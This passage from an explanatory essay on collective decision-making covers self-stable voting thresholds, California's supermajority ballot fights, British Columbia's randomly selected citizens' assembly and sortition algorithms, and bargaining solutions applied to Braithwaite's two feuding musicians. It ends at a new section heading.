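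The theorem's requirement that a rule always choose itself means that its winner can't change when losing candidates drop out. A rule that elects one of five candidates might compete with two other rules, each of which would elect a different loser. The vote on rules is then the original election without the other two losers, and the rule chooses itself only if it elects the same candidate as before. Plurality fails on Malkevitch's ballots, because its winner changes from A to E without B and C. This requirement is closely related to Arrow's independence condition, and Koray and Slinko's proof starts from it and follows the ideas of Arrow's proof to show that the rule must be a dictatorship.

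Koray and Slinko think the test is too strict because it compares a rule with alternatives that no society would use. They suppose instead that a constitution limits the alternatives, for instance to rules that never pick an option when everybody prefers some other option. Dictatorships still pass, and Koray and Slinko prove that the only other rules that do are what they call Pareto anti-dictatorships. Such a rule discards any option that everyone likes less than some other one, then picks whichever remaining option a particular voter likes least.

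They argue that this rule is efficient, takes everyone's rankings into account and gives nobody an unfair advantage. It is still hard to imagine a town adopting it. Each candidate in Malkevitch's election is somebody's first choice, so the rule would discard none of them. If the chosen voter were one of the 37 who put A last, A would win, despite losing to every other candidate head to head. Limiting which rules can be considered does allow one that isn't a dictatorship, but someone has to justify the limit first. Koray and Slinko accept this, and treat the constitution as expressing norms that the society already holds.

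All of this assumes that people value a rule only for the winner it produces. Koray and Slinko point to work by Nicolas Houy that assumes the opposite, so voters might reject a dictatorship on principle even if it would benefit them. Dietrich's voter, who believes in the Borda count although it hurts their candidate, is an example. Most people probably care about both the rule and the winner, and Koray and Slinko expect that a combined theory may appear.

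### Rules that a group would keep

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, require only that a group which already has a rule would not use it to adopt another. The rule doesn't have to beat every rival. They also restore some of the ignorance that Buchanan and Tullock relied on. Voters know how inclined they are towards change in general, but don't yet know what the next proposal will be.

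In their model, *n* voters will face a choice between the status quo and a change. A voting rule is a threshold *s*, the number of votes a change needs in order to pass. Each voter *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of favouring the change when it comes, independently of the others, and gets a utility of 1 if the decision goes their way and 0 if it does not. A voter's expected utility from a threshold is therefore the chance of getting their way under it:

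Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × Pr(at least s − 1 others favour change) + (1 − pᵢ) × Pr(at most s − 1 others favour change)

A threshold *s* is self-stable if no other threshold would make *s* or more voters better off. Once people know which side they are on, a vote on the threshold cannot alter the result, because supporters of a change who are too few to pass it are also too few to lower the threshold.

Barbera and Jackson give the example of a group of five. Members 1, 2 and 3 each have a probability of 1/2 of favouring change, member 4 has 3/8 and member 5 has 3/16. With a threshold of three, member 5 gets her way if she favours the change and at least two others do, or if she opposes it and at most two others favour it. The chance of that is 3/16 × 41/64 + 13/16 × 47/64, or about 0.717. Working out the other cases in the same way gives the following table.

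| Threshold | Members 1–3 (each) | Member 4 | Member 5 | Who would vote to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.251 | Everyone, to 2 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.605 | 0.465 | Members 4 and 5, to 3 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.717 | Members 1, 2 and 3, to 2 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.684 | 0.824 | Members 1 to 4, to 3 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.821 | Everyone, to 4 |

In every row, enough members want a different threshold to get it adopted, so no threshold is self-stable, and the group could go back and forth between two and three forever. This may matter little in practice. Members 1, 2 and 3 prefer two to three by only 0.002, so if amending the rules took even a little effort, they would probably stay with three, which is ordinary majority rule.

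Some groups always have a self-stable threshold. If everyone is equally likely to favour change and the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even if each member has a 99% chance of opposing any change, because in a split of, say, three to two, each member is more likely to be among the three and so wants the larger side to win. The threshold a voter prefers depends on how likely they are to favour change compared with the others. A group with two types of voter also has at least one self-stable threshold, though it need not be majority rule. With three or more types there may be none, as in the group of five.

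Limiting the options solves the problem here too, because a self-stable threshold always exists if the group rules out thresholds below a majority. It is the median of the voters' favourites among the remaining thresholds, which is three for the group of five. A separate reason for the limit is that if half the voters can pass a change, the other half can reverse it, and this could repeat indefinitely.

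Most constitutions have a separate rule for amendments. Barbera and Jackson describe a constitution as a pair (*s*, *S*), with *s* for ordinary decisions and *S* for changing *s*. A self-stable pair, in which *s* would survive any vote held under *S*, always exists. Majority rule for ordinary decisions with unanimity for amendments is one, since somebody will always object to raising or lowering the threshold from a majority. Majority rule with the more familiar two-thirds requirement for amendments can fail to be self-stable. In a group of 16, suppose 11 members each have a 99% chance of favouring change and five have a 1% chance. The 11 want a threshold below a majority, and they make up more than two-thirds of the group, so they can vote it through.

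### Stable and still hard to defend

Barbera and Jackson say they are not trying to show which constitutions are better. Another of their examples shows why that question is separate from whether a constitution would choose itself. In a group of ten, six members each have a 99% chance of favouring change and four each have a 1% chance. The six would most like a threshold of four votes, and the four would most like a threshold of eight.

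Suppose the group starts with majority rule, or six votes. The six members who like change use their votes to lower the threshold to four. But four votes are now enough to change the rules, so the four cautious members raise the threshold to eight. It stays there, because the other six can't get the eight votes needed to lower it. About nine times in ten, all six will want a change and all four will oppose it, and the change will fail.

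Majority rule would have given the members a higher total expected utility than a threshold of eight, as it does in every group in the model. Eight has lasted because it is self-stable, which majority rule was not, but that gives the six no reason to accept it. They would have done better to leave the threshold alone, and a far-sighted group might have done so, but voters in the model compare only the current threshold with the proposed one. The same risk exists wherever a procedure may replace itself, as the first procedure could in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a powerful AI should do.

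Which rule a group keeps can also depend on where it started. In the group of 16, thresholds of 6, 12, 13 and 14 are all self-stable. The same people would keep either 6 or 14 if they already had it, and the model does not cover how they came to have it. Requiring unanimity for amendments makes still more rules stable. The group of ten would then be unable to leave any threshold from four to eight, because every move within that range harms somebody. This is a more exact form of the early reviewers' objection to Buchanan and Tullock. Compensation might make change possible again, but the model does not include payments.

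### California's thresholds

In California, changing a voting rule once took fewer votes than passing a measure under it. Until 2000, school bond and tax measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but a statewide proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. A group too small to pass a tax could therefore still be large enough to change the threshold for passing one. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered the threshold to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have met either the old threshold or the new one. Barbera and Jackson call such an arrangement inherently unstable.

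The old arrangement was unstable, but that doesn't show whether the change was justified. Opponents could say that a narrow majority had removed a protection meant to restrain narrow majorities. Supporters could ask why a third of the voters should have been able to block school funding.

A simple majority can raise a voting threshold as well as lower one. In 2017 the courts ruled that local taxes proposed by citizens needed only a simple majority, while those proposed by local governments needed two-thirds. An anti-tax group, the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, qualified a proposition for the November 2026 ballot that would have required two-thirds for both. It would also have cancelled some taxes that had already passed with smaller majorities, according to CBS News' *Citizens' initiative tax measures under scrutiny due to only needing simple majority*. State legislators had a countermeasure,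 ACA 13, on the same ballot. It would have required any initiative that raised a voting threshold to pass by that same threshold, so the association's proposition would have needed two-thirds.

ACA 13 was a practical version of the demand that a rule should pass its own test. CSDA's *Protect and Retain the Majority Vote Act (ACA 13)* describes the requirement as applying to initiatives that increased thresholds, so a later measure like Proposition 39 could still have lowered one with a simple majority. This one-sided requirement favoured people who wanted taxes to be easier to pass, even though the demand for consistency sounds impartial.

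Voters never decided on either measure. In June 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders negotiated a compromise, as the reporter Antonio Ray Harvey describes. The association withdrew its proposition, the legislature took ACA 13 off the ballot, and a milder amendment replaced them as Proposition 43. It would have required a two-thirds vote for future local special taxes, including those proposed by citizens. CalMatters' *Proposition 43* (2026) describes it as a deal to keep the stricter proposal off the ballot. The two sides had agreed on what voters would be offered before voters saw it. Voters could still reject Proposition 43, and in November they did, as CBS News' *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects* reports.

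Voters in North Dakota, South Dakota and Utah rejected 60% thresholds for various ballot measures in the same month. Missouri voters approved an amendment that bars their legislature from requiring more than a simple majority for initiatives. Edwards writes in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process* that legislatures had put on the ballot all five of that month's proposals to restrict the initiative process, including California's. Citizens had proposed both measures to protect or expand it.

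## British Columbia's citizens' assembly and the choice of an electoral system

In California, politicians and campaigners settled what the ballot would offer voters. In 2003 the government of British Columbia, Canada, gave that job to citizens picked by lot. They would study ways of electing the provincial legislature and could propose one new system, which would then go to a referendum. The province used first-past-the-post, or plurality voting in single-seat districts. The final report of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004), gives two examples of what people disliked about it. In 1996 the party with the most votes lost the election, and in 2001 the opposition won 42% of the vote but only two of the 79 seats.

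### What the government settled first

Premier Gordon Campbell told the legislature that the people, not "power brokers", should design the rules of democracy, as Bell, Bennett and colleagues record in *The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly*. His government still had to design the assembly, so it hired Gordon Gibson, a former party leader, to draw up a plan, and accepted most of his advice. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Summary of Recommendations* gives the government's reasons where it overruled him.

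The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Terms of Reference and Duties of the Chair* limited members to considering how votes turn into seats. Any new system had to fit the Canadian constitution and the Westminster model, in which the government answers to the legislature. Some people wrote to the assembly asking for compulsory voting or a directly elected premier, but it had no power to propose either. Members could also recommend only one system, so a voter who wanted a different reform would have to choose between the recommended system and first-past-the-post. A ballot with two or more reforms would have needed its own counting rule.

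The government excluded elected politicians, recent candidates, party officers and the immediate families of sitting legislators because it wanted members without a direct stake in the outcome. Gibson had proposed that volunteers at local meetings elect 79 members from among themselves, one from each district. His method would probably have favoured people who are good at impressing strangers. The government doubled the number of members and replaced the elections with a draw to avoid campaigning.

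### Drawing the members

Elections BC, the province's election agency, drew names at random from the voters' list, with equal numbers of men and women in each district and age groups in proportion to the census. The technical volume of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) reports that staff wrote to 23,034 people, of whom 1,715 said they were interested and 964 came to a selection meeting. Staff then put the names of those still willing into envelopes marked only with sex and district, and drew one man and one woman for each district.

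This guaranteed a balance of sexes and regions, but not of ages.

| Age | Adults in the province (%) | People who replied (%) | Assembly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 25–39 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| 40–55 | 32 | 35 | 35 |
| 56–70 | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| 71 and over | 14 | 7 | 6 |

People between 56 and 70 were keen to take part, unlike those over 70. Staff tried to balance ages when they invited people to the meetings, but the final draw did not account for age.

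Giving every district the same number of seats also gave people unequal chances of being selected. North Coast had 9,410 adult women and Penticton-Okanagan Valley had 24,990, and each district supplied one female member. If women in both places were equally willing to serve, a woman in North Coast was more than two and a half times as likely to be selected. Allocating seats in proportion to population would have evened out the chances, but remote areas would have had fewer members.

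The opposition leader, Joy MacPhail, warned in the legislature that the draw might produce no Aboriginal members. She proposed letting the chair add up to four people, drawn at random from groups that the first draw had missed. She put the Aboriginal share of the population at about 2%. On that figure, a purely random draw of 158 people would include about three Aboriginal members on average, and would include none about 4% of the time. The attorney general, Geoff Plant, replied that doubling the size of the assembly had made such additions less necessary. This was a reasonable point, since a draw of 79 members would have had about a 20% chance of including none. He also objected that letting the chair choose members would weaken the principle of random selection. The amendment lost by 64 votes to 2.

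After the draw, staff found that no Aboriginal people had been selected, apart from one member who had recently discovered Métis ancestry. The chair, Jack Blaney, asked the government to change the rules, and it let him add an Aboriginal man and an Aboriginal woman from among those who had attended the meetings. The legislature had refused much the same thing within the previous eight months. The additions brought the assembly to 160 members, or 161 with Blaney, who could vote only to break a tie.

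### Lessons, hearings and three votes

Members spent six weekends between January and March 2004 learning about electoral systems. Two political scientists on the staff wrote the course, and a group of mostly academics reviewed it. Members' average rating of how informed they felt rose from 4.3 to 9.11 on a scale of 0 to 10. They rated the staff's lectures the most useful part, so a biased lecturer could have had considerable influence. Most of the evidence that the teaching was fair comes from the assembly's own surveys, though Vaughn Palmer of the *Vancouver Sun* also praised the staff's integrity.

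The assembly then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. The staff estimated that 70 to 80% of the submissions that named a system favoured some kind of mixed-member proportional system (MMP). Under MMP, people vote for a local representative and for a party, and parties receive extra seats to bring their totals into line with the party vote. The assembly later rejected MMP by about four to one. If the submissions had counted as votes, the province would have held its referendum on MMP instead. The people who wrote submissions had chosen to take part, while the members had been selected by lottery and had studied for months. It is hard to say whether the selection or the study led the members to a different choice.

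In the autumn the members agreed on three aims: proportional results, effective local representation and more choice for voters. The aim of local representation ruled out systems based purely on party lists, and proportionality ruled out majority systems such as instant runoff. That left MMP and the single transferable vote (STV).

STV elects several representatives from each district. Voters rank the candidates, and anyone who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat. The assembly chose the Droop quota, which is just over the total vote divided by one more than the number of seats. With 100,000 votes and four seats, the quota is 20,001, which at most four candidates can reach. A winner's surplus votes pass to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the last-placed candidate drops out, as in instant runoff. A party with 40% support in such a district can therefore expect about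 two of the four seats, whereas first-past-the-post might give it all or none.

The members worked out a version of each system for the province and then voted by secret ballot. On 23 October they preferred STV to MMP by 123 to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping first-past-the-post, and 146 to 7 to recommend STV. The staff had drafted the sequence of votes, and the members had amended and adopted it. The order probably made no difference, unlike in Arrow's example. STV beat MMP and was far more popular than the existing system, so it would have won in any order unless members had changed their votes.

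### 57.69% and the 60% threshold

The assembly could recommend a new system by a simple majority, but the government required at least 60% of voters to approve it in a referendum, along with a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. Campbell argued that a change this significant should have the support of a great majority. MacPhail relayed reformers' complaints that the threshold was too high, but the legislature approved the referendum conditions unanimously.

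On 17 May 2005, 57.69% of voters supported the single transferable vote (STV), with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, according to Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005). STV failed because it needed more than a simple majority. In the 2001 election, the governing party had won 77 of the 79 seats with almost the same share of the vote, about 58%.

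The government held a second referendum in 2009 with the same thresholds. Elections BC's *Statement of Votes* (2010) records that STV got 39.09% of the vote and a majority in only eight of 85 districts. First-past-the-post got the other 60.9%, which would have met the thresholds set for STV. In a postal referendum in 2018, voters rejected proportional representation again, by 61.3% to 38.7% on a turnout of 42.6%, according to CHAT News Today's *B.C. voters reject switch to proportional representation for third time*.

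The 2005 and 2009 referendums differed in several ways, which weakens the argument that the 60% threshold spared the province a reform most voters opposed four years later. In 2005 voters answered yes or no to the assembly's recommendation, and in 2009 they chose between two systems. The government thought that voters in 2005 had lacked a map of the new districts, so it had one drawn up before the second vote, and it gave each side $500,000 for its campaign. Any of these changes might have affected how people voted, as might other political events in those four years. If STV had passed in 2005, voters could eventually have judged it from experience, and the assembly had recommended a review after three elections.

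### Why a lottery needs quotas

More than nine in ten of the people who received a letter in British Columbia never said they were interested. Low response is the main practical difficulty with sortition. A simple lottery represents a population well if everyone it picks agrees to serve, but when many decline, the kinds of people who volunteer are over-represented. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that graduates, for example, tend to accept more often.

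Organisers usually correct for this with quotas. They draw a panel from the pool of volunteers, and it must contain, say, 19 to 21 women out of 40, with similar limits for age, education and other traits. Quotas correct only for the traits they cover. British Columbia had no quota for education, so nothing in its draw would have offset a surplus of graduates.

Quotas for single traits can also miss combinations of them. A panel of four with two women and two young people may consist of two older women and two young men. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) makes this point about young women. A quota for every combination is rarely possible. Six traits with three categories each give 729 combinations, far more than most panels have seats, and *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes that the number of quotas can grow exponentially. Somebody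 has to decide which groups a panel must reflect, and chance determines whether it reflects the others.

### Equal chances, for people or for panels

Quotas conflict with another attraction of lotteries, the equal chance they give everyone. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten that must be half graduates and half non-graduates. Each graduate has a chance of 5 in 80, or about 6%, while each non-graduate has a chance of 5 in 20, or 25%. No selection method can meet this quota and give all the volunteers the same chance.

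Some methods make volunteers' chances of selection more unequal than they need to be. Flanigan and colleagues studied LEGACY, a program used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of citizens' assemblies. It filled a panel one person at a time, choosing at random among volunteers whose selection seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. They compared it with their own program, LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. LEXIMIN builds a set of panels that meet the quotas, assigns each a probability, and draws one using those probabilities.

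They tested both programs on data from ten real panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so equal treatment would have given each a 6.4% chance. LEGACY gave some of them a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave nobody less than 2.6%. LEXIMIN was fairer in all ten cases, and substantially fairer in nine. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used it to select more than 40 panels.

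Volunteers report their own traits, so dishonest ones could exploit a weakness in LEXIMIN. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that LEXIMIN raises low chances of selection without regard to how high other people's chances become. Someone who falsely claims a trait that is scarce among the volunteers could become almost certain of a place.

Giving each person an equal chance of selection also doesn't determine which people serve together. Suppose eight people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one woman and one man, one of them young and the other older. The volunteers are one young woman, one older man, three older women and three young men. The young woman can serve only with the older man, but any older woman can serve with any young man, so there are ten possible panels.

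If each panel is equally likely, the young woman and the older man each have a 10% chance of being chosen and everyone else has a 30% chance. To give everyone a 25% chance, an organiser could sort the eight volunteers into four fixed pairs and draw one pair. But each older woman could then serve with only one of the three young men, and whoever chose the pairs would have decided which one.

De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, treat this as a reason to make the choice of panel as random as possible. Their program MAXENTROPY gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This is equivalent to drawing names out of a hat and redrawing until the panel meets the quotas, a procedure that is easy to explain to the public but would take far too long to carry out. MAXENTROPY worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems. Individuals' chances of selection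 were less equal than under methods like LEXIMIN but more equal than under LEGACY, and the panels tended to contain a wider mix of trait combinations. When they left out a set of quotas, such as those for age, MAXENTROPY's panels were also more likely to meet them by chance.

A second program, FAIRMAXENTROPY, lets organisers fix each person's chance of selection and randomises everything else. For the eight volunteers, it could keep everyone at 25% by giving the young woman's panel a 25% chance and each of the other nine about 8.3%. Organisers no longer need to choose fixed pairs, but they must still choose the quotas and decide how much equality between individuals matters. De Azevedo and Gölz argue that MAXENTROPY leaves organisers no discretion once the quotas are set. That is an advantage, but organisers exercise most of their discretion when they set the quotas.

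### Whose names go into the hat

Somebody must first decide who is eligible for the draw. British Columbia used its voters' list, which MacPhail estimated could leave out some 800,000 people. The government ran a registration campaign, and 75,000 people registered or updated their details. Even a complete list would have contained only people who could vote under existing law.

This brings back the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the people. One common answer is to give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Frederick Whelan argued in a 1983 essay that this answer is circular. Who is affected depends on the decision, so a group would first have to decide who was affected, and it would need a rule for who could take part in that earlier decision.

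In 2007 Robert Goodin defended a version that avoids the circle by including everyone any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this could mean giving almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Critics find this impractical, and some also reject the principle behind it. Robert Nozick had already pointed out that a woman's choice between four suitors greatly affects all four, yet none of them is entitled to a vote. David Miller argues that democracy also depends on trust and common loyalties, which a group may lose if its membership keeps changing to fit the issue.

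The choice of an electoral system is a hard case for the principle. Jeff Bray, a member of the legislature, said that the assembly might be settling how the province would vote for the next 150 years. Most of the people such a decision would affect had not yet been born. The politicians whose seats were at risk were among those with the most at stake, and the government kept them out of the assembly for that reason. Being affected can give people a motive to bend the result as well as a claim to be heard. Politicians could still vote in the referendum, which seems a reasonable compromise, although they had also set the terms for both the assembly and the referendum.

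### When nobody has a better claim

Once there is an agreed list of eligible people, the case for a lottery is fairly strong. If thousands of people have an equal claim to a seat in an assembly, choosing one of them for a particular reason would treat the others' claims as weaker. The seat can't be divided, so the closest they can get to equal shares is an equal chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues quote the political theorist Fredrik Engelstad, who considered this the strongest moral argument for sortition. A lottery also prevents seats from being given out for bad reasons, such as friendship or bribery.

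*Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, a 2025 philosophy paper, builds on John Broome's view that people's chances should match the strength of their claims. Some philosophers judge fairness by results instead. The two views lead to different conclusions about the assembly's missing Aboriginal members. If fairness depends on chances, a fair draw that selects no Aboriginal people wrongs nobody. MacPhail cared about the result, and Blaney eventually did too, adding two members. Someone who judges by chances could still defend his decision by arguing that Aboriginal people had a stronger claim to be present because of their special constitutional role in the province, which MacPhail had mentioned. But the argument for a simple lottery depends on everyone having an equal claim.

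The argument also covers only who gets a seat. A volunteer whose envelope was not drawn can accept that the person drawn had an equal claim to the seat, but this is no particular reason to agree with the assembly's recommendation. A supporter of first-past-the-post could accept every step of the draw and still vote no in the 2005 referendum.

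## Bargaining: two musicians and the value of a threat

Voting and lotteries leave some people with a result they would have refused. In a bargain anyone can refuse, so what each party gets depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what they each have if the talks fail.

In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) tried to show that mathematics could help settle moral disputes. In his example, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats and can hear each other through the thin walls. Both want to play in the evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their preferences as scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

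| What happens in an evening | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

The scores come from choices between gambles. Luke's score of 1/2 for listening to Matthew means that he is indifferent between that and a coin toss that decides whether he plays alone or both play at once.

Braithwaite's answer was that Luke should play on 17 evenings out of every 43 and Matthew on 26. Matthew gets more because he has less to lose if they can't agree. Both would then play at once, which is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. He can therefore hold out for a better deal. This is called a threat advantage, though Matthew can benefit from it without making a threat.

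To reach these numbers, Braithwaite had to compare Luke's gains with Matthew's. *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Suppes, 1958) explains how. A "prudential" player makes his own worst result as good as possible, and a "counter-prudential" player keeps the other's best result as low as possible. Braithwaite assumed that each man would gain equally by switching from the prudential strategy to the counter-prudential one while his neighbour stayed prudential. With the scores above, this makes one point of Matthew's worth 1.2 of Luke's. On that scale, 17 evenings for Luke and 26 for Matthew give both men the same gain over playing at the same time.

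Suppes admired the attempt but doubted Braithwaite's unit. Braithwaite defended it mainly with the geometry of a parabola, and Suppes did not think that would much influence two quarrelling neighbours. Suppes seems right, because the division depends on an assumption that neither neighbour has any particular reason to share.

### Four solutions to one problem

The mathematician John Nash had given bargaining its standard form a few years earlier. A bargaining problem consists of the utilities the parties could reach by agreeing, called the feasible set, and the utilities they get if they don't agree, called the disagreement point. A solution is a rule that picks one agreement for any such problem.

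Suppose two parties can agree on any pair of utilities (*u₁*, *u₂*) where *u₁* + 2*u₂* is at most 12, *u₂* is at most 4, and neither utility is negative. If they fail to agree, both get zero utility. Four well-known bargaining solutions each give a different agreement.

| Solution | What it picks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest total utility | (12, 0) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each party could gain | (7.2, 2.4) |
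| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | (6, 3) |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains, as large as possible | (4, 4) |

The utilitarian solution gives everything to the first party, because the first loses two units for every unit the second gains. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the first party could get at most 12 and the second at most 4, so the first must get three times as much as the second, and the largest such pair is (7.2, 2.4). Nash's solution maximises *u₁* × *u₂*, which on the line *u₁* = 12 − 2*u₂* equals *u₂*(12 − 2*u₂*). This is greatest when *u₂* is 3 and *u₁* is 6. If both parties gain the same amount *u*, then *u* = 12 − 2*u*, so each gets 4.

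Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), argued for his solution by listing conditions that a reasonable one should meet:

1. Pareto optimality: no other agreement would be better for one party without being worse for the other.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
3. Scale invariance: changing the zero point or the unit of one party's utility makes no real difference to the agreement.
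4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, and the disagreement point stays the same, the parties still choose it.

Only Nash's solution meets all four conditions. The last shares its name with one of Arrow's, but Arrow's concerns people changing their rankings of other options, while Nash's concerns options disappearing.

The usual objection to it is that lost options can matter. Suppose the second party can no longer get more than 3. Nash's solution stays at (6, 3), even though the second party now gets its maximum and the first gets only half of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (8, 2) because the second party's maximum has fallen.

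Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced this condition in 1975 with individual monotonicity. Roughly, a party should not end up with less when new agreements let it do better at every level of utility for the other party and leave the other's best possible result unchanged. Nash's solution can violate this condition. If the original problem gains one agreement worth (10, 2.8), along with the lotteries that mix it with existing ones, the second party can now get at least as much as before, whatever the first party gets. But Nash's solution moves from (6, 3) to (10, 2.8), so the second party ends up with less. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (7.2, 2.4) to (9, 3), and both parties gain.

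The egalitarian solution meets both the independence and the monotonicity conditions, but it is not scale invariant. If the second party's utilities are doubled, each party gains 6 units, which is (6, 3) in the old units. The utilitarian solution is even more sensitive to scale. Tripling the second party's utilities moves it from (12, 0) to (4, 4) in the old units, which takes that party from nothing to its maximum. These two solutions therefore require interpersonal comparison. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky do not, since neither agreement changes when one party's utilities are multiplied by any positive number.

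Nash's solution doesn't measure the two parties' gains in a common unit, so a supporter can't tell the second party that (6, 3) is an equal sacrifice or the greatest total benefit. The supporter has to argue from Nash's conditions instead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no solution meets every condition one might reasonably want. It compares this with Arrow's theorem. The comparison seems fair, and someone still has to choose which condition to give up.

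### What moves the agreement

Now suppose the second party can secure 2 units without a deal. The feasible set is the same, but Nash's solution now maximises *u₁* × (*u₂* − 2), so it moves from (6, 3) to (4, 4). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also moves, to about (5.3, 3.3). The utilitarian solution does not depend on the disagreement point and stays at (12, 0), which the second party would refuse.

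Giving the second party more weight has the same effect as giving it a better fallback. A weighted version of Nash's solution raises each gain to a power before multiplying them, and if the second party's power is twice the first's, the result is again (4, 4). The result is also (4, 4) if the second party brings along a relative who has the same interests and counts as a third party with equal weight. Somebody has to decide who the parties are and how much each counts before anyone can apply Nash's formula, just as somebody has to draw up the list of voters before an election.

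Parties can also try to move the disagreement point. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives a solution both from conditions like those above and from a model of how people negotiate. In this fuller theory, each player first commits to a threat, which becomes the disagreement point if they fail to agree. A player benefits from choosing a threat that would hurt the other side more than themselves.

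Luke's share of the evenings depends heavily on what happens if the two musicians fail to agree. Braithwaite assumed that both would play. Suppose instead that their landlord bans music until they agree, so that failure means silence. Silence is the worst outcome for Matthew, but Luke prefers it to both playing at once. The table gives Luke's share under each assumption.

| Solution | If failure means both play | If failure means silence |
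|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/14 (7%) | 13/42 (31%) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4/11 (36%) | 27/62 (44%) |
| Equal gains, taking the 0-to-1 scores as comparable | 7/23 (30%) | 12/23 (52%) |
| Equal gains, in Braithwaite's unit | 17/43 (40%) | 26/43 (60%) |
| Largest total, taking the 0-to-1 scores as comparable | 0 | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* gives the first three shares in the middle column, although it has a misprint, 4/14, where the formula gives 4/11. The landlord's ban exactly reverses the result in Braithwaite's unit, so Luke gets the 26 evenings, even though the men's preferences, the unit and the rule are all unchanged.

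The choice of solution matters just as much. If both play when bargaining fails, Luke's share ranges from nothing to 40%, depending on the solution. Nash's solution gives him so little because he benefits greatly from any deal. Even if Matthew played every evening, Luke's utility would rise from 0 to 1/2 because the two would no longer play at once.

Matthew also has a reason to misreport his preferences. If he claimed to like both of them playing as much as hearing Luke alone, his score for both playing would rise from 1/9 to 2/9, and Nash's solution would give him every evening. An arbitrator would need a way to check whether the noise really bothers him so little.

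### Rawls's objection and the contractarian reply

John Rawls raised the best-known objection to Braithwaite's division in 1958 and repeated it in 1971. He changed the instruments, making Matthew a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. Braithwaite's method then lets Matthew play whenever he likes. If Matthew plays every evening with or without an agreement, no deal can improve on what he already has. Luke can only keep quiet or play his sonatas over the drums.

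Rawls thought it was clearly wrong to divide evenings "to each according to his threat advantage", because this rewards Matthew for being hard to annoy, which has nothing to do with how much either man deserves to play. He objected to taking people's preferences and positions as they are and calling the outcome fair, though not to game theory as mathematics or as an account of how selfish people might behave. A fair bargain, he argued, needs a starting point that is itself morally acceptable. His own theory tries to supply one by imagining people who choose principles without knowing their place in society, and so can't tell which terms would favor them.

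Rawls kept to this view in later work. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes his restatement that a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time. Rawls had in mind wealth and political power as well as advantages like a musician's tolerance for the trumpet.

Contractarians reply that a bargain must respect what people can get without it. The philosopher David Gauthier, who built a theory of morality on bargaining in 1986, treats moral rules as terms that people with partly conflicting interests could each benefit from following. If an agreement leaves somebody worse off than no agreement, that person has no self-interested reason to keep it. In the numerical example, a second party who can secure 2 units alone will reject (12, 0), however large the total. Gauthier's preferred solution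 matches Kalai–Smorodinsky when there are two parties, so if both musicians play when they fail to agree, it would give Luke 4 evenings in 11.

This is a good reason to consider the disagreement point when predicting which deals will last, but a weaker reason to think the deals are fair. Luke may accept 17 evenings because they are better than the din and still deny that Matthew's tolerance of noise entitles Matthew to nine more. Gauthier partly concedes this. He rules out bargaining from advantages that people gained by making others worse off, so a slave-owner could not use slavery as the fallback. It is unclear how this restriction applies to the two neighbours, because each spoils the other's evening by playing. The restriction is also a moral judgement about the starting point, which Gauthier has to make before the bargaining begins.

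Buchanan and Tullock's factory raised the same problem, since its neighbours had to pay for clean air only because the factory was already smoking. In real disputes a law often settles the matter. A rule against noise after eight o'clock would favour Luke, and a lease that allows music would favour Matthew. Luke could also ask why utilities should matter at all. If the two men have equal claims to play, they could alternate evenings, as many neighbours would.

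### Bargaining between moral theories

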